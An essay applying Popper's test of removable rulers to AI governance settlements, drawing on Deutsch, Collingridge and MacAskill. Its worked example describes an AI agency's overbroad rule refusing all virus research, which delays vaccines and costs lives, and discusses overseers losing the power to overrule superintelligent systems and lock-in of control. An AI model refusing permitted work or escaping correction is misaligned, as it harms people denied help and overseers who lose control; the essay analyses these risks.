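# Judging an AI transition by whether its mistakes can be corrected

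## Popper's question: how can bad rulers and policies be removed?

Karl Popper (1902–1994) was an Austrian-born philosopher best known for the view that scientists make progress by finding and discarding errors. He held much the same view of politics. He thought that a good constitution lets people remove bad rulers and policies without bloodshed, and that a sensible reformer takes steps small enough for everyone to see which one went wrong.

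That view supplies a test for AI settlements. An *AI settlement* is a lasting arrangement, established by law, treaty, force or technical fact, about who builds, controls and benefits from advanced AI. Some settlements would be deliberate, such as a treaty giving one international body the sole right to train the largest models. Others could arise without anyone agreeing to them, for example, if a company got so far ahead that nobody could compete with it or overrule it. The test is the settlement's *error-correction capacity*, meaning how well people can find its mistakes, judge them and undo them in time, without violence.

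Popper thought it was a mistake to start thinking about politics by asking who should be in charge. That is a natural first question about advanced AI, and possible answers include an elected government, an alliance of democracies or an unusually careful company.

### Why "who should rule?" is the wrong question

Popper wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) in New Zealand during the Second World War and called it his war effort. The first volume attacks Plato, who asked who should rule the state and answered that the wise should. Popper objected to the question more than to the answer. He argued that people who ask it are bound to reply "the best" or "the wisest", or in later centuries the people, the industrial workers or the master race. Such replies settle very little, because even those who give them admit that actual rulers are often neither good nor wise, and that good and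 wise rulers are hard to find.

Popper thought that rulers had rarely been above the average, morally or intellectually, and often below it, but he said his argument did not depend on this. It requires only the premise that governments are sometimes bad. If they are, it makes sense to prepare for the worst leaders while hoping for the best. The question then becomes how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage.

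Popper thought the old question of who should rule rested on an assumption he called the theory of unchecked sovereignty, which holds that somebody must have practically unlimited power and only the choice of ruler remains. He thought this was factually false, because even the most powerful tyrant depends on secret police, henchmen and hangmen, and has to buy them off or play them against each other. He added that this holds only as long as one man cannot gather enough physical power to dominate everyone else. That condition was safe to take for granted in 1945, but it is less safe with AI, which might do the henchmen's work.

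Popper also thought the theory of sovereignty was inconsistent. If the majority is sovereign and votes for a tyrant, a believer in majority rule must oppose the tyrant, because he is not the majority, and also obey him, because the majority chose him. Plato had noticed this problem with democracy. Popper added that the same problem arises with every other sovereign. The wisest man may judge it wise to let the best man rule, the best man may judge it right to hand power to the majority, and the law may require obedience to one man.

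Popper based his alternative on the badness of tyranny, without claiming that majorities are good. He distinguished governments that the ruled can dismiss without bloodshed from those that they can remove only by a successful revolution, "that is to say, in most cases, not at all". He called the first type democracy and the second tyranny, and said he did not care about the labels. Democracy in this sense requires both institutions for dismissing rulers, such as general elections, and social traditions that stop the people in power from easily destroying those institutions. A constitution that provides for elections would not qualify without such traditions. Popper compared institutions to fortresses, which need a good design and a good garrison.

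More than forty years later, in *From the archives*, an essay for The Economist, Popper (1988) complained that readers had not understood how different this theory was. He restated the problem as how to build a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence. This differs slightly from the 1945 wording, in which the aim was to limit the damage a ruler does. Courts, vetoes and divided powers serve that aim as much as elections do. Getting rid of the ruler is a narrower aim, and the difference matters when Popper recommends particular institutions.

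In the essay, Popper says that majorities are not always right, and he declines to say that they are even usually right. He points out that the Athenians knew this and kept ostracism so that they could banish a popular leader as a precaution, without a trial or any finding of guilt. He calls dismissal by majority vote a "very imperfect procedure" but the best anyone has yet invented. Its advantage is that voters who make a mistake can vote again. For the same reason, he held that no majority, however large, may abolish the means of removal. He accepted the harsh consequence, which he had already drawn in 1945, that a bad policy in a democracy is preferable to submission to a tyranny, however wise or benevolent, as long as people can still work for peaceful change.

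Popper gave two reasons to prefer a government that can be removed, even over a wise tyrant. In *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), an essay for the German news magazine *Der Spiegel*, he argued that a government has a strong motive to keep voters content if they can throw it out, and loses that motive if it knows it is safe. This argument works well against lazy or selfish rulers but not against a truly benevolent one, who needs no such motive. For that case, Popper argued that a dictator, even a benevolent one, "would rob all others of their responsibility", and so of their rights and duties as human beings.

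Unlike the rest, this argument applies even to a ruler who never makes mistakes, so it is the part of Popper's theory that would survive if someone built a machine that governed better than any parliament. It also has the least support, because it rests on a moral conviction that responsibility for one's own affairs is worth having even if the results are somewhat worse. The essay offers nothing to persuade people who do not share that conviction. They still have to deal with the argument from error, because somebody must first establish that the ruler is benevolent and competent and will stay so, which are the things people most often get wrong.

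### One insurance rule against a whole economy

People can remove a bad policy only if they can tell that it is bad, and Popper's account of reform is mostly about how they could tell. He called reform in limited, reversible steps, each aimed at a known problem, *piecemeal engineering*. *Utopian engineering* means remaking a whole society to match a blueprint of its final form. A piecemeal reformer may privately picture an ideal society, but works on the most urgent evils. Popper thought it was easier to reach agreement this way, because people who are suffering can say so, whereas hardly anyone can judge a design for a perfect society.

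Unemployment insurance was one of Popper's examples of a suitable object for reform. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state pays benefit for 26 weeks and officials suspect that too many claimants lose their homes while looking for work. They extend payment to 39 weeks and change nothing else. A year later, evictions among claimants have fallen from 6 to 4 per cent, and the average spell out of work has grown by two weeks. Other causes may have played a part, but taxes, wages, rents and courts work as they did before, so the longer payment is the most likely cause of both changes. If voters think the longer spells out of work outweigh the fall in evictions, parliament goes back to 26 weeks.

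Now suppose the same state redesigns its economy. In one year it abolishes private renting, fixes wages centrally, guarantees everyone a job, merges the insurers into a ministry and replaces the tax system. Evictions fall, and national output falls by 8 per cent. The state can't tell which of the five changes caused these results, since each might have been harmless alone and ruinous in combination with another. Five changes, each made or not made, give 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and the state has seen only two of them, none and all. With ten changes there are 1,024 combinations, and it has still seen only two. Parliament can't go back either, because the landlords have gone, the insurers' staff have other jobs, and the old prices are out of date.

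A small step, in Popper's sense, can affect everyone, as a new tax may. Popper wanted reformers to change one institution at a time, so that they could learn how it fits with the others and make a mistake without turning people against reform altogether. He agreed with the objection that socialism in one village would prove nothing about socialism in a country. He thought the village experiment was itself utopian, because it remakes the whole structure of a tiny society, whereas a useful experiment changes one thing within ordinary life.

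Engineers sometimes design a whole factory at once. Popper argued that they can do this because they and their predecessors have already built models, run older factories and made mistakes. Wholesale planning works only within the range of experience that piecemeal work has already supplied. By this reasoning, a complete blueprint is least suited to something nobody has done before.

Rebuilding a society also suppresses criticism, even when the planner has no malice. The work inconveniences many people for a long time, and they complain. A planner who stopped for every complaint would never finish, so he learns to ignore complaints and then to silence the ones he thinks unreasonable. But he can't silence only those, so he loses the reasonable complaints too, and with them his chance of learning whether his measures do what he intended. *The Open Society as an Enemy* (Alexander, 2024), a philosophical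 study of how free societies turned against openness, gives an example from the Soviet Union. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev demanded to know why sofas were getting bigger and why chandeliers were so heavy that they might pull out of the ceiling. The planners were measuring success by the quantity of raw material used, so the factories used more of it.

A blueprint for a whole society also takes longer to carry out than one planner's career, and successors may not want what the founder wanted. Alexander compares this to London's Elizabeth Line, a 42-kilometre railway first proposed in 1919 and opened in 2022. Remaking a society is a vastly larger project, and if the aim changes halfway through, the sacrifices made so far may turn out to have led away from the new aim.

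Planners are also tempted to explain failure away. By the time results disappoint, people have given up a great deal for the blueprint and powerful interests depend on its success, so it is much easier to blame saboteurs than to admit that the design was wrong. In the second volume of *The Open Society*, Popper observed that people who are sure they know how to make heaven on earth are the most likely to believe in conspiracies, since they need someone to blame when they fail. And if nobody can tell which of five changes caused the fall in output, nobody can show that saboteurs did not cause it. The minister who extended benefit to 39 weeks can admit that the change did not work with much less embarrassment. Popper hoped that politicians in her position might even start to look out for their own mistakes, which he called the whole secret of scientific method.

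### From rulers to policies and explanations

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and admirer of Popper, widened the criterion in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A society can be wrong about its rulers, its policies, and the explanations of why those policies should work. Deutsch therefore judged political systems by how easily people can detect that a ruler or policy is a mistake and remove it without violence. He gave no separate weight to the quality of the leaders and policies a system happens to produce.

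Deutsch's objection to asking "Who should rule?" comes from the theory of knowledge. He followed Popper in rejecting empiricism, in the sense of the doctrine that scientists derive their theories from what they observe. On their view, theories start as guesses, and observation serves to weed them out. Deutsch argued that "Who should rule?" makes the same mistake in politics, because it looks for a source (royal blood, the right education, the will of the majority) that will certify the choice in advance. The question also invites violence. If the purpose of politics is to put the right people in power, then any ruler before them is illegitimate, and anyone who opposes them once they rule is opposing what is right.

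In the insurance example, the explanation was that people lose their homes because their benefit runs out before they find work. If evictions had stayed at 6 per cent, that would have counted against the explanation. But if the voters merely dismiss the government, and the next one keeps the 39 weeks for the same reason as before, the voters have removed a ruler without correcting anything. The same could happen with AI. A settlement would satisfy the letter of Popper's criterion but fail Deutsch's if it let member states dismiss the head of an international AI agency every four years while nobody outside the agency could examine the theory of safety on which it worked.

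Deutsch's version requires more, including things no constitution can provide, above all a habit of free criticism. It also led him to disagree with Popper about compromise. In *The Open Society*, Popper treats compromise as an ugly word for something useful, and counts the prospect of reaching one in favour of piecemeal reform. Deutsch distrusted compromise because the resulting policy may be one that nobody thought would work, so nobody has to give up an idea when it fails. He had a point about learning, but a society that waited for one side to get its way entirely might not stay peaceful long enough to learn much.

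### Reforms that need many parts at once

The insurance example favours Popper's approach because it involved a single problem. *Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering* (Afisi, 2020) discusses an objection that the Turkish philosopher Gürol Irzik made in 1985. Irzik read Popper as telling reformers to change as few variables as possible and to keep the changes small. Reformers who follow this advice will learn what each change does, but they will not get much done in a reasonable time. If they change several things at once, they will get more done but struggle to tell what caused what. Irzik had Turkey in mind, and Afisi, who teaches in Lagos, adds African countries where many problems need work at the same time. Afisi also remarks that people can want a decent pace of reform without being revolutionaries. Society also keeps changing while reformers test each change.

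Afisi proposes a statistical remedy. Social scientists use regression analysis to estimate the separate effects of several causes acting together, and randomised trials to compare people who received a measure with people who did not. Afisi argues that a reformer with such tools can change many pieces at once and still learn from mistakes, and should count as piecemeal.

Regression can separate two causes only if they sometimes occur apart. If some provinces get the wage plan first and others get the new tax system first, analysts can compare them. They can't do this if the whole country gets everything on the same day, and no technique can make up for the missing comparison. So a government can learn from a many-part reform if it introduces the parts unevenly, but the effects of the national blueprint in the earlier example remain as hard to untangle as Popper said.

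Alexander makes a stronger objection that doesn't depend on delay, which is that single steps can lead the wrong way. Suppose a city's welfare is scored at 5. New housing on the outskirts alone lowers it to 4, because nobody there can get to work. A new railway alone also lowers it to 4, because it runs to empty fields. Both together raise it to 8. A reformer who tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will undo each change and stay at 5. Alexander compares this to the fitness landscape in evolutionary biology, where a walker who only goes uphill gets stuck on the nearest hilltop with a mountain in view. For problems that interlock like this, he recommends "multifaceted" engineering, which redesigns a set of policies together without redesigning society, and accepts that things may get worse on the way. His examples are Roosevelt's New Deal in the United States and the reforms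 of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after 1945.

There is also evidence that a series of sensible fixes can produce a bad system. Econlib's *fine tuning policy* gives American health insurance as an example, drawing on a book by the economists Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav. Policymakers passed a policy to fix a problem, the policy had problems of its own, and they kept adding policies to fix those.

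Popper anticipated some of this. *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (Cornelissen, 2014) points out that in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he said he had put no limit on the scope of a piecemeal reform. Piecemeal engineers differ from utopian ones by keeping an open mind about how much needs changing, so they may take bold steps. Utopian engineers have decided beforehand that a complete reconstruction is possible and necessary.

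The reply saves the theory from Irzik's maxims, but Cornelissen objects that it leaves the distinction resting on the reformer's attitude. Popper's philosophy of science had offered a sharp criterion for telling science from its imitations, but he offers nothing comparable here. He also applied the piecemeal label broadly. He described Lenin's New Economic Policy, which brought money, markets and private property back to an entire country, as a kind of piecemeal engineering. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he regarded the early Soviet experiments in general as piecemeal while he was writing his political books.

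It seems better to judge a reform by the concerns that led Popper to care about its size than by size itself: whether people can trace effects to causes, complain freely, and go back. Attlee's reforms do well on the last two. Within a few years, his government made bold changes, nationalising major industries and founding the National Health Service. It lost office at the 1951 election, and its successors returned most of the steel industry to private owners but kept the health service. Changing many things together does make it harder to learn which of them failed, so the bolder the reform, the more it matters that somebody can still undo the whole package.

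### What the criterion leaves open

Popper thought electoral law offered a practical answer to his question. Under proportional representation, where each party's seats match its share of the vote, parties multiply and coalitions become normal. No party in a coalition is fully responsible for what the government did, so voters cannot hold any one party to account. A governing party that loses its majority can find a small partner and stay in power under the leader voters have just rejected. With two big parties, Popper argued, responsibility is clear, election day becomes a "Day of Judgment", and a beaten party has to ask itself what it did wrong. Postwar German history gives his argument some support, since voters did not remove an entire governing coalition at a federal election until 1998.

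The inference is still shaky. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Popper overlooked divided government in the United States, one of his two model countries. When one party holds the presidency and the other a chamber of Congress, as often happens, voters have as much trouble assigning blame as they would under a coalition. The system in Britain, his other model, can remove a government whose party won the most votes, as happened to Attlee's in 1951. Popper's argument in Der Spiegel also seems inconsistent. He listed a vote in parliament among the proper ways to bring down a government, but complained when a small party brought one down that way by changing sides.

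In a newsletter essay on what he calls Popper's criterion, Kuypers describes Britain and the United States as meeting it by opposite means. Britain concentrates responsibility in a prime minister whom parliament can remove, while the United States divides power so that each branch can check the others. Both methods have a basis in Popper's work. In 1945 he asked for rulers' powers to be balanced against other powers, and in 1988 he asked for governments that answer fully for what they do. These demands conflict, because each additional check on rulers also gives them another excuse. The criterion rules out any arrangement that nobody can get out of, but it gives no rule for weighing restraint on rulers in office against clear responsibility at the end of their term. Popper was less dogmatic about this than his argument sounds. He told his German readers that he only wanted to restart the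 debate and was not advising every democracy to give up proportional representation.

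## How to test whether an AI settlement can correct its mistakes

Popper asked how people can get rid of bad rulers and policies, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he gave relatively little thought to designing the institutions they would need. The philosopher Jeremy Shearmur, who once worked as his assistant, thinks *The Open Society* suffers from this neglect. Anyone who wants to apply Popper's question to an AI settlement has to break it into smaller ones first.

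The procedure starts with naming a decision and the people who make it. They might belong to a government, a company or a treaty body, or they might be the authors of the rules that govern an AI system's behaviour. Six questions follow:

1. Who would notice that the decision was a mistake?
2. Who may judge whether it was?
3. Who can order a change?
4. Who can enforce the order if somebody resists?
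5. What would replace the thing removed?
6. How long would all this take?

The *corrector* is the person or body with both the right and the power to undo the decision or remove those who made it. Ordering and enforcing appear separately in the list because one person or body often has the right and another has the power.

A settlement fails the test if any one of the steps needed to correct a mistake is missing. A fair court, for example, does no good if nobody finds out that there is a case to bring. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, applies similar logic to six conditions for legitimate authority over AI. An arrangement that meets only five of them still has a specific, identifiable deficiency. One condition is corrigibility, which means having effective ways to correct, constrain and if necessary shut down AI systems. This requires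 both technical safeguards and an institution with the authority to compel changes, so an off switch that nobody is allowed to use would not be enough, nor would a court order that engineers have no way to carry out.

### Testing one rule at an AI agency

Suppose twelve states have given the sole right to train the largest models to the imaginary international agency whose member states can dismiss its head every four years. To prevent biological weapons, the agency has trained its models to refuse all help with research on dangerous viruses. This rule is so broad that it also delays work on vaccines. Some vaccines arrive two years late, and people die who could have lived. Could anyone correct this mistake?

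A council of the member states formally governs the agency, but a small team of staff wrote the rule, which would not be unusual. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, agreed in an April 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that even in the leading AI companies, only a few people have primary responsibility for the models' personality.

The governing board of a project that builds superintelligence could end up with a great deal of power. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill points out that whoever builds such a system must decide whose instructions it follows, and that the most obvious choice is to give the project's board the last word. If progress is fast enough, and such systems go on to do almost all the work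 in the economy, the board could become something like a world government without anyone having planned it. A test that covered only parliaments and ministries would miss this possibility.

Vaccine researchers would notice that their work was slow, but they would have trouble showing that the rule was to blame. They would need to compare the model with a version that lacked the rule, and only the agency has one. If the agency lets outsiders make the comparison, somebody will probably spot the mistake within months. Otherwise the delays will look like ordinary bad luck.

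Somebody then has to judge the complaint. The team that wrote the rule would be judging its own work, so an independent panel seems better, but it too needs some idea of what evidence should change its mind. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) examines the provisions for change in four prominent sets of AI rules, including the European Union's AI Act. None of them specifies what information would trigger a change. It is unclear, for instance, what the EU would have to learn before it removed a type of system from its high-risk list. The paper does not treat this as necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency also have limits. But the omission leaves the vaccine researchers unsure what they have to prove, and a reluctant panel can always ask for more evidence.

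If the panel sides with the researchers, its findings still have to reach a body with the power to require a response and carry out the correction. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on national control over AI, calls this "authoritative corrigibility". In the example, the agency's head might receive the panel's report and ignore it. The member states could dismiss the head at the end of the four years, but the next head might keep the rule. The settlement needs some way for the council to overrule the agency on a single policy.

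Suppose the council votes to narrow the rule and the staff refuse because they believe terrorists would take advantage. The member states could stop paying the staff, or cut off electricity to the data centres if those are within reach. But if the data centres are all in one country and its government sides with the staff, the other eleven states cannot enforce the order, even though it is valid.

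The council could also lose its power gradually, without a confrontation. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which deals with AI systems far more capable than their overseers, cites the dictators of the Roman republic and the emergency powers in modern constitutions. Both involved great authority granted for a limited purpose, and both tended to expand and become normal when the conditions that restrained them weakened. The paper warns that people would leave more and more to a superintelligent system as it visibly outperformed them on a growing range of problems. After ten years of this, the council in the example would still have its votes but might have nobody who understood the subject well enough to overrule the agency.

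If the council can correct the rule only by withdrawing the model, every hospital that relies on it needs a replacement. When a public service tries to leave its cloud computing provider, Tran writes, engineers have to rewrite applications, move large datasets and rebuild customised models, and staff need retraining. A government can keep full legal authority over a service and still have no practical way to change suppliers without interrupting it.

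For most real settlements, some of these questions will have unclear answers. Tran separates formal arrangements from evidence that they work, and finds that the published indicators for the United States, China and France mostly don't measure whether correction works. Where evidence is missing, he leaves the question open, which is the right rule for a scholar comparing countries. It seems too generous for a settlement that might become permanent, where people ought to count a link as missing until somebody has seen it work. The council could find out easily by ordering a harmless change and timing how long it takes to happen.

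### Whether correction comes in time

A complete chain of correctors must also work quickly enough to fix a mistake before the *point of no return*, after which even people who see the mistake can't undo it. This point may come with *lock-in*, an event that leaves far fewer long-run outcomes likely. For example, a dictator might automate the army and no longer need anyone's loyalty.

A simple model compares the two speeds. Call the average time to correct a mistake T_correct, and the average time until lock-in puts it beyond correction T_lock. Assume that correction and lock-in arrive independently of each other and at constant rates, so that the chance of either in the coming month is the same however long people have already waited. Then:

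Chance that correction comes first = T_lock / (T_lock + T_correct)

With 10 years to lock-in and 3 years to correct, the yearly rates are 1/10 and 1/3. The chance that correction comes first is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which is 10/13, or 77 per cent. With 2 years to lock-in, the chance falls to 2/5, or 40 per cent. If people could then cut the time for correction to 1 year, the chance would rise to 2/3, or 67 per cent.

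The chance of correcting a mistake before lock-in depends only on the ratio of the two times. Delaying lock-in from 2 years to 6 would help as much as speeding up correction from 3 years to 1, so quicker inspectors and legislatures can help as much as slower AI development. With lock-in 2 years away, a 90 per cent chance would require people to find and fix the mistake in under three months on average, which few legislatures could manage. If a link is missing, T_correct is infinite and the chance is zero, however distant lock-in may be.

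These numbers are an illustration. Nobody has measured either time for a real AI settlement, and the assumptions are false in ways that matter.

Correction has to go through stages, so it doesn't arrive at a constant rate. Suppose the 3 years consist, on average, of a year to notice the mistake, a year to get an order and a year to enforce it. If lock-in is 2 years away on average, each stage has a 2/3 chance of finishing in time. The chance that all three do is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 30 per cent, compared with 40 per cent under the formula. If correction always took exactly 3 years, the chance would be only 22 per cent.

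The rate of lock-in probably won't stay constant either. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that his colleagues' best guess is something like five years of progress in one once AI automates AI research. At that pace, 10 years of progress would take 2 calendar years. If lock-in depends on how far AI has advanced, the chance of correction would drop from 77 to 40 per cent even though no institution had become any worse. Legal scholars call the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change the "pacing problem", and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) gives it as one reason why AI policies are so hard to evaluate. AI might also speed up correction. Kolt and colleagues think automated oversight may become necessary, despite its own risks, because people checking by hand could not cover enough systems.

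Lock-in and correction are also not independent. A company that is pulling away from its rivals gets closer to lock-in, and it also gets more lawyers and more control over the evidence, which slows correction down. A frightening accident could speed correction up by leading a parliament to do in a week what it had put off for years.

The formula also covers just one mistake. If a settlement makes three, each with its own point of no return and a 77 per cent chance of correction, the chance of correcting all three is 46 per cent.

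### Collingridge's dilemma

In the model, the time it takes to notice a mistake is one more delay. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought the problem was worse, because a mistake also becomes harder to fix during that time. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his best-known statement of the problem, from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

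*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that little is known about a new technology's effects early on because the technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. Later, other things come to depend on it, a process Collingridge called entrenchment.

Leaded petrol went through both stages. American companies began selling it in 1923 because lead stopped engines from knocking. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* recounts how the findings of the leading scientific authority on lead in the 1930s came to determine a limit for safe exposure that was wrong. That scientist, Robert Kehoe, worked for the company that made the additive. Meanwhile, refiners and car makers designed their products around lead. The United States government did not order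 general reductions until 1973, and it banned leaded petrol for ordinary road vehicles only from 1996. Every link in the chain was eventually in place, including a replacement fuel, but the process took 73 years, and nobody could undo the harm to the children who had grown up breathing the fumes.

Waiting for better evidence can itself be a mistake, because the case for intervening can weaken as the evidence improves. Kolt and his co-authors compare AI with an epidemic. Closing a border works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. By the time they know a great deal, closing the border may achieve nothing.

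Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. Like Popper, who influenced him, he assumed that people would keep making mistakes, and he advised them to prefer decisions that are cheap to correct. He defined the *control cost* of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken. If nobody knows this cost in advance, he recommended options with low fixed costs, because people lose less by abandoning them.

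Suppose a government wants AI for its tax office. It can spend £1 billion on a data centre designed around one company's model, or rent the same service on one-year contracts at £250 million a year. Over five years, the data centre saves £250 million. But if the government finds after a year that the model treats some taxpayers unfairly, it can switch suppliers having spent only £250 million if it rented. If it built the data centre, it has spent £1 billion and will be tempted to explain the unfairness away. Collingridge would have advised renting and treated the extra £250 million as the price of being able to change course.

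Collingridge also listed warning signs: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. The largest AI data centres have all of them. They may also be subject to what he called the hedging circle, which he observed in energy policy. Planners expected demand to grow and built extra capacity in case it did. Consumers then used more because supply was plentiful, which made the forecast seem right. He thought competition made things worse, because rivals who all expect the same future try to perfect one design and stop looking for alternatives.

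Collingridge concluded that people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. Genus and Stirling object that some problems, such as climate change, seem to call for urgent and sweeping action. The same may be true of a dangerous AI system. Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct holds up better than his preference for small steps. A worldwide ban on training some type of model would be drastic, but governments could lift it the following year. Publishing one model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, is a small step that takes an afternoon, but nobody can recall the copies.

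### Other measures of success

Some people would rather judge an AI settlement by how close it brings the world to an ideal society. Popper's main objection to pursuing such an ideal was that a planner who changes everything at once cannot tell what caused the results. In Forethought's essay *Viatopia* (January 2026), MacAskill emphasises our ignorance of what an ideal society would be. Members of every generation have been confident that they knew, and their descendants have found the errors obvious. He expects our generation to be no exception, so even a planner with perfect knowledge of causes and effects could build the wrong society.

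Survival is a much weaker standard than the ability to correct mistakes. The error-correction test requires survival, since people can't correct anything if they are all dead, but a worldwide tyranny could survive for a million years and still fail the test.

The two standards can also lead to different choices of settlement. If any of a hundred groups could release an engineered plague or lose control of a superintelligence, it might be safest to give one group all the power. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that many people who worry about human extinction favour intense concentration of power, and that this is "not an insane view". He rejects it because a single ruler would probably have mistaken moral views and would seldom meet an equal who could challenge them. The settlement would fail the error-correction test for much the same reason. But someone who thought extinction was almost certain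 otherwise could still reasonably choose it, so the disagreement is largely about how likely extinction is.

In the Forethought essay, MacAskill proposes aiming for *viatopia*, a halfway stage at which society is already heading for a near-best future, even if nobody can yet describe one. He counts a future as near-best if it is at least 90 per cent as good as the best we could have. He compares us to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should go but can see that higher ground would help. A society could likewise aim for things that would be useful whatever it later decided to do, including scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help it choose its direction, such as keeping a wide variety of futures possible and organising debate so that better arguments win out over time.

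Much of this would also improve error-correction capacity, but MacAskill presents viatopia partly as an alternative to Popper. He identifies Popper's piecemeal engineering with what the futurist Kevin Kelly called protopianism, in which people solve the most urgent problems one by one without a larger view of where society should go. He sees a lot to be said for it but thinks it is insufficient for the transition to superintelligence, when many huge problems will arrive at once and people will need some way to rank them. For example, they might have to choose between speeding AI up to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to gain time for wisdom and security. A reformer who always turned to the most visible evil might choose speed, because disease is killing people now and nobody is yet suffering under a permanent AI-powered dictatorship. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000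 Hours, suggested that an AI that might kill everyone soon is a near-term problem too. MacAskill answered that its danger is harder to evaluate, and that a protopian would still have no grounds for calling it much more important than other problems.

This is a good argument against relying on piecemeal engineering alone. It has less force against Popper's politics as a whole, because his rule that no majority may abolish the means of removing its rulers supplies a rough ranking. By the same reasoning, people should put protecting their power to correct mistakes ahead of ordinary benefits, because without that power they can't recover from their other mistakes. Nobody could use this ranking to work out how many deaths from disease would justify a 1 per cent smaller risk of lock-in, but the definition of viatopia is no more help with that.

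Wiblin also asked whether viatopia was a vacuous idea, since it seems to mean getting into a good position to reach a good future. MacAskill conceded that it was "not the most substantive thing" and called it a framework for organising thought, but argued that it still leads to different advice. For example, a utopian might hand the world over to an AI that followed the right moral theory, but someone who wanted viatopia would refuse.

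The error-correction test is easier to apply than a test of whether a society is on track for a future 90 per cent as good as possible, which nobody can observe. People can check, for example, whether a council can overrule an agency. But the error-correction test may be too easy to pass. MacAskill rejects "easy eutopia", the view that a society will get most of the way to the best future if it removes the obvious evils and keeps developing its technology. If he is right, people could correct every mistake that anyone complained about and still miss most of what they might have had, because people rarely complain about lacking something nobody has imagined.

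### Who decides what counts as an error?

People can't correct a mistake unless they recognise it as one, and none of the six questions includes a standard for deciding what counts as a mistake. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, and in January 2025, as Kolt and colleagues record, President Donald Trump revoked it. Supporters of the two presidents disagreed about whether the revocation corrected a mistake or made one, but the process for changing the policy worked equally well either way.

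Popper did have a partial standard, which was that public policy should aim to reduce suffering and leave the pursuit of happiness to individuals. Philosophers call this negative utilitarianism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave poverty, unemployment, national oppression, war and disease as examples of miseries that everyone can identify. By this standard, the agency's rule on viruses was plainly a mistake once it began to cause deaths.

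Negative utilitarianism has a well-known flaw as a complete theory, which the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958: it would require a ruler who could kill everyone painlessly to do so, since that would end all suffering. Nobody should give it to a powerful AI system as a goal. It works better as a way of deciding which complaints to hear first, which is closer to how Popper used it. Even then, it leaves out those who can't complain, such as future generations and AI systems, if the latter turn out to be capable of suffering.

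People often don't need a shared standard to agree that a policy has failed, because it fails by its makers' own standard. The agency's staff wanted to stop weapons and had nothing against vaccines, so showing them what their rule did is enough. Popper made a similar point in his essay for The Economist, where he quoted Pericles as saying that only a few people may originate a policy but "we are all able to judge" it. Popper thought that having lived under a policy gives us at least some qualification to judge it.

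Disagreements about aims are harder. Two people who disagree about whether AI systems should have legal rights may still agree to keep the question open, since each would want another chance if they lost the first vote. Both then have a reason to support the same error-correcting institutions, even if they don't agree on what counts as an error. This reasoning won't persuade someone who is sure enough of the answer to want it made permanent. The best argument to offer them is that many people have been just as sure and turned out to be wrong.

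A settlement might also change the standards by which people judge it. If most voters took their political advice from the agency's own models, they could come to regard its failures as achievements. Those with the power to correct its mistakes would keep that power but see no reason to use it. A majority can also be content because the harm falls on somebody else. So it matters who is entitled to complain and where they get their information. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* requires that affected parties have the practical ability to challenge, review and override decisions. But Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for never explaining how to determine who is affected, and they think later writers still struggle with the problem. Whoever drafts an AI settlement will have to decide who counts as affected, will probably get it wrong, and should let people challenge that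 decision too.

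## How advanced AI could make a mistake permanent

People can challenge a decision only while somebody can still change it. Anyone assessing an AI settlement therefore needs to know what could end that ability, and whether it would end suddenly or gradually.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer possibilities still have more than a trivial chance. Human extinction is one of the paper's examples.

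Suppose four arrangements for controlling advanced AI each have a 25 per cent chance of prevailing in the long run: control by a single state, an alliance, a balance between rivals, and a ban. A war then leaves one state with all the largest data centres, which raises the chance of single-state control to 97 per cent and lowers the others to 1 per cent each. By this definition, the war locked in single-state control, even if no law requires it and the winner could give up its position at any time.

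The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in by whether key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it is hard to say who has to find change impossible. If a ruler builds guards that dislike a certain change, for example, it is unclear whether the guards are unable to make it or just unwilling. They admit that their own definition treats a rash decision to freeze one person's idea of society in the same way as the settled view of a thoughtful society that would still listen to a new argument. Only the thoughtful society passes the error-correction test, so someone who finds that an outcome will probably last still has to ask who could reverse it.

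In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill prefers the phrase in his title to "lock-in". "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas in many of the cases that worry him, powerful people could change society but keep choosing not to. It also suggests that everything stops changing. But if the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligence, its government might change many times over the following centuries, and the future would still depend on which country had won. By persistent path-dependence he means effects that could easily have turned out otherwise, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably make the future better or worse. His personal judgement, for which he gives no calculation, is that about a third of the variance in how good the future might be will disappear this century,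 mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

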